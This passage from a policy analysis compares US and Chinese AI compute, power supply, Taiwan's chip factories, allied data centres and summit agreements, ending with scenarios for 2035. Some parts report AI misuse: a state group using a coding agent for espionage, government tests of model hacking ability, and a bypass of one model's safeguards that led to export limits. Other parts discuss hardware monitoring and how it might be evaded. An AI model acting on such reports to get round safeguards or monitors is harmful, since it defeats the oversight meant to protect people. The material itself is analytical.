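| Nvidia's yearly output if Taiwan stopped | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 5 | Up to 10 |
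| Huawei's yearly output from Chinese parts | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 8 to 18 |

The United States has about ten times as much compute as China in 2026 and adds more than ten times as much during the year. Power shortages would have had to limit new American sites to between 1 and 2 GW to hold US growth down to China's level.

A power shortage could greatly limit American companies' compute by 2028 without letting China catch up. Morgan Stanley analysts, cited by Reuters, forecast a 44 GW power shortfall for American data centres between 2025 and 2028. With chips as efficient as those expected in 2028, that much power could run 78 million H100e. Even without that compute, American companies would still have at least five times as much as China.

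By 2030 the top of China's range for yearly growth almost reaches the bottom of the American range. If China made 18 million H100e that year and the United States added only 6 GW of sites, American companies would add about 21 million. The American stock would still be two and a half times as large as China's, because it would include the much bigger additions of earlier years. Musk's prediction that China will far exceed the rest of the world therefore seems very unlikely to come true by 2030, even if every assumption favours China.

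China does best on resilience. If production in Taiwan stopped now, Huawei could produce about as much computing power from Chinese parts as Nvidia could from plants outside Taiwan. If it stopped in 2030, Huawei might produce more. But Chinese fabs need foreign spare parts and engineers, which they would probably lose in the same crisis. The United States would also keep its much larger stock of working chips. China's electricity supply is more secure because it depends less on imported equipment.

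America's power shortage will also probably ease sooner than China's chip shortage. American developers can get round the grid with gas engines in a year or two, while China needs several years to expand HBM production. But the United States could face a chip shortage again. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that the supply of ASML's EUV machines would become the world's main limit by 2030, at perhaps 200 GW of AI compute a year. That is almost ten times what the United States is adding now, so its power supply would have to grow enormously before EUV machines became a tighter limit than electricity.

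### Does wide use matter more than total compute?

Some analysts think comparing totals misses how China could win. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the best models are becoming interchangeable and that the advantage will go to whichever country uses AI most widely. Graylin says the American lead in models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, and that recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. According to JPMorganChase, DeepSeek estimates that its V4 model trails American models by three to six months.

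Open models make this argument stronger. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen models and run them on their own computers, and people have downloaded them more than 700 million times, by Graylin's count. A factory in Brazil that runs Qwen on its own servers adds to Chinese influence without using any Chinese compute. Small models can run on laptops and phones.

China also has enough compute to give its whole population a chatbot. If 1.4 billion people each asked for 100 replies a day, at Ostrovsky's figure of 10¹⁴ calculations per reply, they would need the equivalent of about 800,000 H100 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed. Demand at busy hours might double that to 1.6 million, about half of what China has.

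AI agents would change the result. If 100 million office workers each had agents that used as much compute per day as 10,000 chatbot replies, serving them would take nearly 6 million H100e. That is far more than China has, but less than a fifth of what the United States has running. Once the work is demanding enough, then, how widely a country can use AI depends on its total compute. Cheaper, better agents would also encourage people to give them more work.

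Low prices for Chinese AI models are weak evidence that Chinese companies can afford to make up for scarce chips with more power. Reuters describes a price war among Chinese developers in which one of them, Zhipu, lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 12 times its revenue. More efficient models reduce the compute needed for each task, but American companies can copy the methods that Chinese developers publish, and they have more chips to use them on.

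Dwarkesh Patel and Huang disagreed about whether a lead of a few months has much value. Patel's example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Because an American company had it first, other American companies could fix their systems before a rival had anything similar. Patel added that a million copies of an AI hacker would be far more dangerous than a thousand. Huang replied that China already had enough compute to train such a model. Both can be right, because training one capable model takes a fixed amount of compute, while the number of copies a country can run depends on its total compute.

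Graylin's case is strongest for everyday uses such as chatbots, translation and factory software, where a model a few months old is good enough. It is weaker for research, cyberattacks and large teams of agents, where more compute keeps producing more results. Either way, it doesn't show that power makes up for chips, because if total compute matters less than people think, so does the electricity to run it.

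### What would make the advantages balance

Abundant power could make up for China's scarce chips if the American build-out were very slow and Chinese chip production took off. On the estimates above, China's yearly additions in 2030 would equal those of an American build-out of about 2 to 5 GW a year. American growth would therefore have to fall by at least three-quarters from its 2026 level, perhaps because of statewide bans on data centres, a long shortage of turbines or a collapse in investment. Even then, American companies could install some of their surplus chips in allied countries with more power.

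Large imports would help China sooner. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in one year and 4.5 million in the next. If that many arrived by the end of 2028, China would have about 12 to 17 million H100e, an eighth to a third of the American total. To catch up, it would need to buy newer chips as well, or many more H200s. Huawei could also make more chips with smuggled memory, but Epoch AI calculates that even smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese manufacturers could supply to it in 2028, costing over $40 billion, would bring its output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

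New ways of running models could reduce the need for HBM, letting Huawei use the phone-type memory that China already makes in large quantities. This is probably the quickest way for China to make use of its abundant electricity, because SMIC appears to have wafers for several times as many Ascends as Huawei can now equip with memory. Nvidia would benefit from the same methods, since it is short of HBM too. But if memory no longer limited either company, American data centres would need power for even more chips, and America's power shortage would matter more than it does now.

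## How the contest could change the international order by the mid-2030s

The United States will probably end 2026 with about ten times as much AI computing power as China. A government can turn such a lead into influence by using the chips itself, deciding who else may use them, or getting other countries to build on its technology. But the lead may not last until the mid-2030s, and many countries that depend on American chips are looking for alternatives.

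### How compute becomes influence

A country with more compute can run more copies of a capable model, which is a large advantage in cyberattacks. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and cites a British government test in which one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. At that price a million attempts would cost £65 million, which any large state could afford if it had the chips. Defenders also need compute, to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

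The Chinese group used an American company's model, so a country can benefit from compute it doesn't own. But the owner or its government can cut off access. The US government already decides who may buy AI chips and, since November 2026, who may rent large numbers of them abroad.

Influence through technical standards is weaker but lasts longer. Once a company has built its software around Nvidia's CUDA or Alibaba's Qwen models, switching is expensive. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents repeatedly link open AI to technical standards and shared interfaces, and that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models at similar rates. American patents hardly ever mention those models, perhaps because company lawyers prefer to leave them out.

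Open models give Beijing little power to coerce, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it. China can withhold later versions, but it can't switch off the current one. An American company that serves a model from its own data centres can cut off access to it within hours.

According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that wide adoption will matter more.

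### Could a compute lead become permanent?

Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) will gain a lasting and perhaps permanent advantage. According to JPMorganChase, this belief pushed the Biden administration towards restricting China's access to technology.

The argument depends on feedback. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, point out that a company with more compute can train better models and do more research. Better models then attract customers and help to build the next generation. If this effect is strong enough, the leader keeps growing faster than its rivals. The lead after t years is:

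**R(t) = R(0) × [(1 + a) ÷ (1 + c)]^t**

If American and Chinese compute both grew by 60% a year, today's tenfold American lead would still be tenfold in 2035. If China's grew by 100% a year while America's still grew by 60%, the United States would have only 1.3 times as much compute as China by then. A large lead can therefore mostly disappear within a decade unless the leader matches its rival's growth or finds a way to stop it.

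Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, argues that the AI race has no finish line because development is continuous and competitors can copy each advance. He notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a country that copies a model's design still needs chips to run it.

Graylin's claim that the best Chinese models are only two or three months behind also looks too optimistic for some tasks. In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code they choose. The best closed models achieved this on about 20 tasks and Kimi K3 on none. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company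 network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less out of them. Even so, anyone with enough chips can now run a Chinese model that sometimes completes such an attack unaided.

Slow military adoption is a better reason for doubt. Graylin says approving a model for classified American military work can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months would disappear before the armed forces could use it. But a government could speed up approval in an emergency, and a country with ten times the compute could still run ten times as many copies of any model it had approved.

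Graylin also argues that a country that built superintelligence first would have to use it at once, in an untested all-out attack, or lose its advantage within weeks or months. The other side would retaliate. The argument doesn't rule out a country widening its lead through economic growth and research, without an attack, but there is little evidence for that so far. JPMorganChase reported in May 2026 that the productivity gains needed to justify AI investment hadn't yet appeared in national economies.

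Forecasts of America's hardware lead over China in 2030 range from 2.5 to 14 times, so the lead could shrink a great deal or grow somewhat. A large but temporary advantage seems likely. A permanent one would require much stronger feedback than anyone has yet measured.

### What other countries can choose

Few countries can choose between complete American and Chinese systems, because Huawei has too few AI chips to export many. China mainly offers open models, which other countries can run on American chips. A government can therefore use technology from both sides if the US government lets it buy the chips.

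American companies already run much of the computing capacity outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 other countries, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, although public information about them is poor. The paper found no named operator for another 36% by value, so the American share of projects with a known operator was 75% by value.

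A government can regulate its own companies abroad, so American law applies to more AI compute than the United States hosts. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China. If American companies operate 48% of the 18% located elsewhere, American law covers about 80% of the total. Adding China's 10% gives 90%, which matches an estimate Woodward and Rogoyski cite for the two countries' combined control. The 48% is only a rough guide to compute, because Richardson and colleagues measured investment and stopped collecting data in 2024.

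A country that hosts a foreign data centre can still tax the operator, inspect the site and insist on local partners, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. They suggest that even a single-digit share of world compute could give a country or bloc leverage like that of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, if it could credibly threaten to take its share offline. But oil exporters own their oil, whereas a host that seized an American data centre would lose access to new chips and model updates, so it could probably use the threat only once.

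The Gulf states offer money, energy and fast approval. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW data centre in ten countries and ranked the United Arab Emirates first, where its lifetime value would be 3.5% higher than in the United States. A typical large project there takes 22 months to start running, compared with 24 in the United States.

The 2026 Iran war has made the Gulf riskier for data centres. In March Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay, 10% higher building costs and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the investment would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States. With a year's delay, 20% higher costs and insurance at 1%, it would fall to sixth place, 7.8% behind. Even the second case may be too mild, because one estimate put the price of war insurance after fighting began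 at 5% of the sum insured.

The Gulf also lacks the electricity to replace American sites. Its countries generated about 800 TWh in 2023, and 10 GW of data centres running continuously would use 11% of that.

Malaysia has attracted Chinese customers who can't buy the best chips themselves, which has brought it under American scrutiny. Washington's November rule singled out Malaysia and four other countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Malaysia can still easily host American-based companies, which are exempt, but it will struggle to build an independent business renting chips to Chinese companies. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the same rule formally ended a Biden-era worldwide licensing system. Most countries therefore face fewer formal limits than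 that system would have imposed.

India has more room to bargain. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the Gulf and has offered foreign data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday. Slow construction is its main problem. The American company Colt bought land in Mumbai and took six years to start running a 100 MW site there. In the Carnegie model, building a year faster would move India from fifth place to second. Faster construction would help India more than another tax break and would make American suppliers, and later Huawei, compete harder for its business.

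### Europe and the models that went dark

Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI compute and is slow to build more. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025 for its programme of large AI data centres, known as Gigafactories, but construction hadn't begun a year later. European companies and governments therefore rely heavily on American models.

In June 2026 foreign users of American AI models learned how quickly they could lose access. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the department acted after someone found a way round the safeguards on the models'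 hacking abilities. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence rule for the more specialised model. International users of the other model regained access on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to Europe's reliance on GPS. The United States could deny other countries the service in a crisis, so Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

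Copying leading AI models would be harder. The cost of developing them grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If Europe spent enough to match a leading model today and then kept its budget flat, in three years it would be spending only an eighth to a fortieth as much as the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller powers negotiate guaranteed access, pool their resources and run open models on hardware they control.

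Open models would reduce Europe's dependence on American developers, but not on American chips. The open model Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, a single copy would fill the memory of ten Nvidia B300 chips, before counting users' data. If Washington stopped new chip sales, Europe could keep running the model on the chips it already had, but it couldn't easily add capacity.

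Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies that would build, run and govern AI together. Members would speed up approvals for one another's investments, develop mineral supplies, and share safety research and incident reports. Canada could offer hydropower and Australia solar power, while Norway and others could contribute capital. The coalition would generate more electricity than China if it included India.

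More data centres in allied countries would help most when American companies have chips they can't power. They would add little while memory supply limits chip production, since the same chips would just go to different places. Trust is the larger obstacle. If Washington wants allies to depend on American AI, it will have to promise not to repeat the events of June, and it will have to make that promise hard for a later president to break.

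### Would Taiwan's factories prevent a war?

If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, China would lose little of its own AI chip production, because export controls already stop Huawei from using TSMC for AI chips. This weakens the argument that the factories protect Taiwan because both China and the United States would suffer from their loss. China would still lose other Taiwanese chips, foreign equipment and a great deal of trade. Those losses should make Beijing cautious, but sanctions after a war would cause much of the same damage even if Taiwan had no chip factories.

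American AI would suffer far more from the loss of Taiwan's chips. The United States is adding about 19 million H100e in 2026, while Nvidia could probably produce less than 1 million a year without Taiwan. But China wouldn't catch up immediately. If a tenth of American chips failed each year without being replaced, about 22 million H100e would still be running after four years. China could also gain little by capturing the factories, because they need foreign parts and engineers to keep working.

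China's claim to Taiwan doesn't depend on chips. In May 2026 Xi told Trump that disagreement over the island could lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). America's support for Taiwan remains conditional despite its dependence on TSMC. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported in September that a White House review was holding up more than $14 billion of arms for Taiwan, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China.

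How much each country depends on Taiwan will change as both build chip factories at home. Most of TSMC's planned advanced plants are in Taiwan, so American companies will probably need the island well into the 2030s. By 2030 Huawei might produce more computing power a year from Chinese parts than Nvidia could without Taiwan, but only if Huawei's suppliers expand very quickly. The prospect of losing chips would then do less to deter China from a war over Taiwan, while the United States would still have much to lose. By the mid-2030s more American factories should reduce the damage from such a war, but they would also give Washington one less reason to defend the island.

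The belief that a lead in AI would be decisive could make war more likely. If Chinese leaders thought that the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, they might think it safer to attack the source of its chips than to wait. JPMorganChase cites researchers at the think tank RAND who advise Washington to prepare for attacks meant to disrupt American progress towards artificial general intelligence.

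### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became a regular subject of their talks. After their May summit in Beijing, both governments spoke of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that the two governments meant different things by the term.

At the September summit in Washington, the two governments set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing early warnings of AI threats, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported. The reporting channel could stop one side from mistaking an AI accident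 for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

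None of these agreements limits chips, data centres or models. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They can reach deals more easily on agricultural trade than on AI.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and a programme to spread AI through international cooperation. Its 2025 action plan promotes open-source work across borders, and Xi repeated the call for openness at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. These proposals should appeal to countries that can't afford to develop their own models. They also suit China, which has strong open models but few chips to sell or rent.

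Graylin thinks the United States and China could cooperate more. He compares the AI contest to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone. Both do best by cooperating if each trusts the other to keep hunting the stag. The comparison suits accident reporting, because neither side gains from the other's accident. It suits limits on military AI less well, because a country could gain an advantage by secretly breaking them. Graylin accepts that security matters are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat. Each government would need a way to check that the other was keeping to the limits.

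### Counting chips to check a limit

Inspectors can count the chips that trained a model more easily than they can see what it has learned. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced logic dies or high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could record how many chips are made each year. They could then visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

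Future chips could help to prove their location by answering signals from servers in known places. The speed of light in optical fibre limits how far a signal can travel in a given time, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server, unless someone has stolen the chip's secret key and is answering from elsewhere.

Nobody knows exactly how many chips China already has. The low and high estimates of smuggled compute alone differ by more than a million H100e. American designers and their suppliers may produce about 40 times that amount in 2026, so if inspectors could count new chips accurately, uncertainty about the old ones would soon matter much less.

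Power use offers a second check, especially on less efficient chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents would need about 80 MW for its computing equipment if it used the same chips as OpenAI's Abilene site. With Huawei's Ascend 950DT, it would need about 350 MW, which would be hard to hide from satellites or grid records. This check will become less useful as chips improve. If energy efficiency kept rising by 40% a year, the 80 MW would fall to about 4 MW by 2035, and inspectors could easily mistake the site for an ordinary factory.

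Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. Billing records and electricity meters are ready to use, and software can identify training runs with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Meters built into chips would be harder to cheat, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started now, they would be in wide use between 2032 and the end of 2034.

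Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler way to allow inference while blocking large training runs. Inspectors could let chips exchange data quickly within a group of 128 but restrict the group's connection to the outside. Text needs little bandwidth, so the group could still serve users, but it couldn't exchange training results fast enough with thousands of other chips. Secret training across many small sites would remain a risk, so inspectors might have to monitor clusters as small as a few thousand chips.

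Ansari warns that the opportunity is disappearing because chipmaking is spreading. A system that could start with a few companies in Taiwan and South Korea would later also need access to many Chinese factories.

Even if each country's compute could be counted perfectly, the two governments would still have to agree on a limit. Beijing would reject a freeze at today's levels because it would preserve a tenfold American lead, and Washington would reject an equal limit because the United States would have to switch off most of its chips. A ban on particular dangerous uses, or a shared pause on the largest training runs, would be easier to negotiate than a limit on total compute.

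### Four outcomes for the mid-2030s

The table describes four ways the contest could develop by 2035. Some could overlap. For example, the world could split into two blocs while the United States kept a large lead.

| Outcome | Hardware in 2035 | Signs by about 2029 | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting US-led lead | The US has at least five times China's compute, and most other countries use American chips | The US adds over 20 GW of data centres a year, while Chinese memory stays two generations behind | American AI companies, their chip suppliers, and allies with guaranteed access |
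| Near parity | China has at least half as much compute as the US | China makes working EUV machines and plentiful advanced HBM, and American construction slows sharply | China, and buyers who can play the two suppliers against each other |
| Two technology blocs | China makes enough chips to equip itself and dozens of other countries | Huawei exports complete systems in volume, and Washington denies chips to countries that buy them | Suppliers with captive customers, and a few large countries that both sides court |
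| Negotiated limits | Both countries declare their large sites and let others count their chips | Chipmakers share production records, and inspectors make trial visits | Countries exposed to accidents or an arms race, and whichever side is ahead when the limits begin |

An American lead is the most likely outcome, at perhaps 45%. American companies start far ahead, and their suppliers still control the hardest steps in chipmaking. But Washington could weaken its position by cutting off friendly customers, as it did in June, or by letting data-centre construction stall. Allies would benefit mainly if they could count on access. Otherwise, they would have better AI than China's customers but little say in how long they kept it.

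A split into two blocs could be almost as likely, at around 35%. China wants to replace American technology, and each new American restriction gives other countries a reason to help it. China could build a bloc without matching American compute. If Huawei made 8 million to 18 million H100e in 2030, as its most hopeful forecasts suggest, it could start exporting a few million a year soon afterwards. Many customers would accept slower chips from a supplier that Washington couldn't cut off, although they would then depend on Beijing. Smaller countries would lose most from a full split, because they would pay more for equipment and might have to choose a side. If Beijing stopped open releases of China's best models and kept them for customers who bought Chinese hardware, that would be an early sign that it was building a bloc.

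Near parity has perhaps a 10% chance. If American compute grew by 30% a year after 2030, China's would have to grow by about 62% a year to reach half the American total in 2035. That assumes China starts from the middle of the 2030 forecasts; the rate would be about 36% from the forecasts most favourable to China and 92% from the least favourable. A Chinese EUV machine that worked reliably by 2030 would make near parity much more likely. So would AI that could do much of the engineering itself, if Chinese companies had enough compute to use it well. Parity would give other countries more choice, but the American and Chinese governments might each fear that the other was about to pull ahead.

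Negotiated limits also have a chance of about 10%. A serious AI accident, or a crisis in which each side feared the other's systems, could raise that quickly. The incident channel agreed in September is a start, but it doesn't yet allow either government to inspect anything. A more convincing sign of progress would be an exchange of verifiable figures on chip production and large data centres. Smaller countries would gain most if they helped to write the rules, since a private deal between Washington and Beijing might simply protect the two countries that already have most of the chips.
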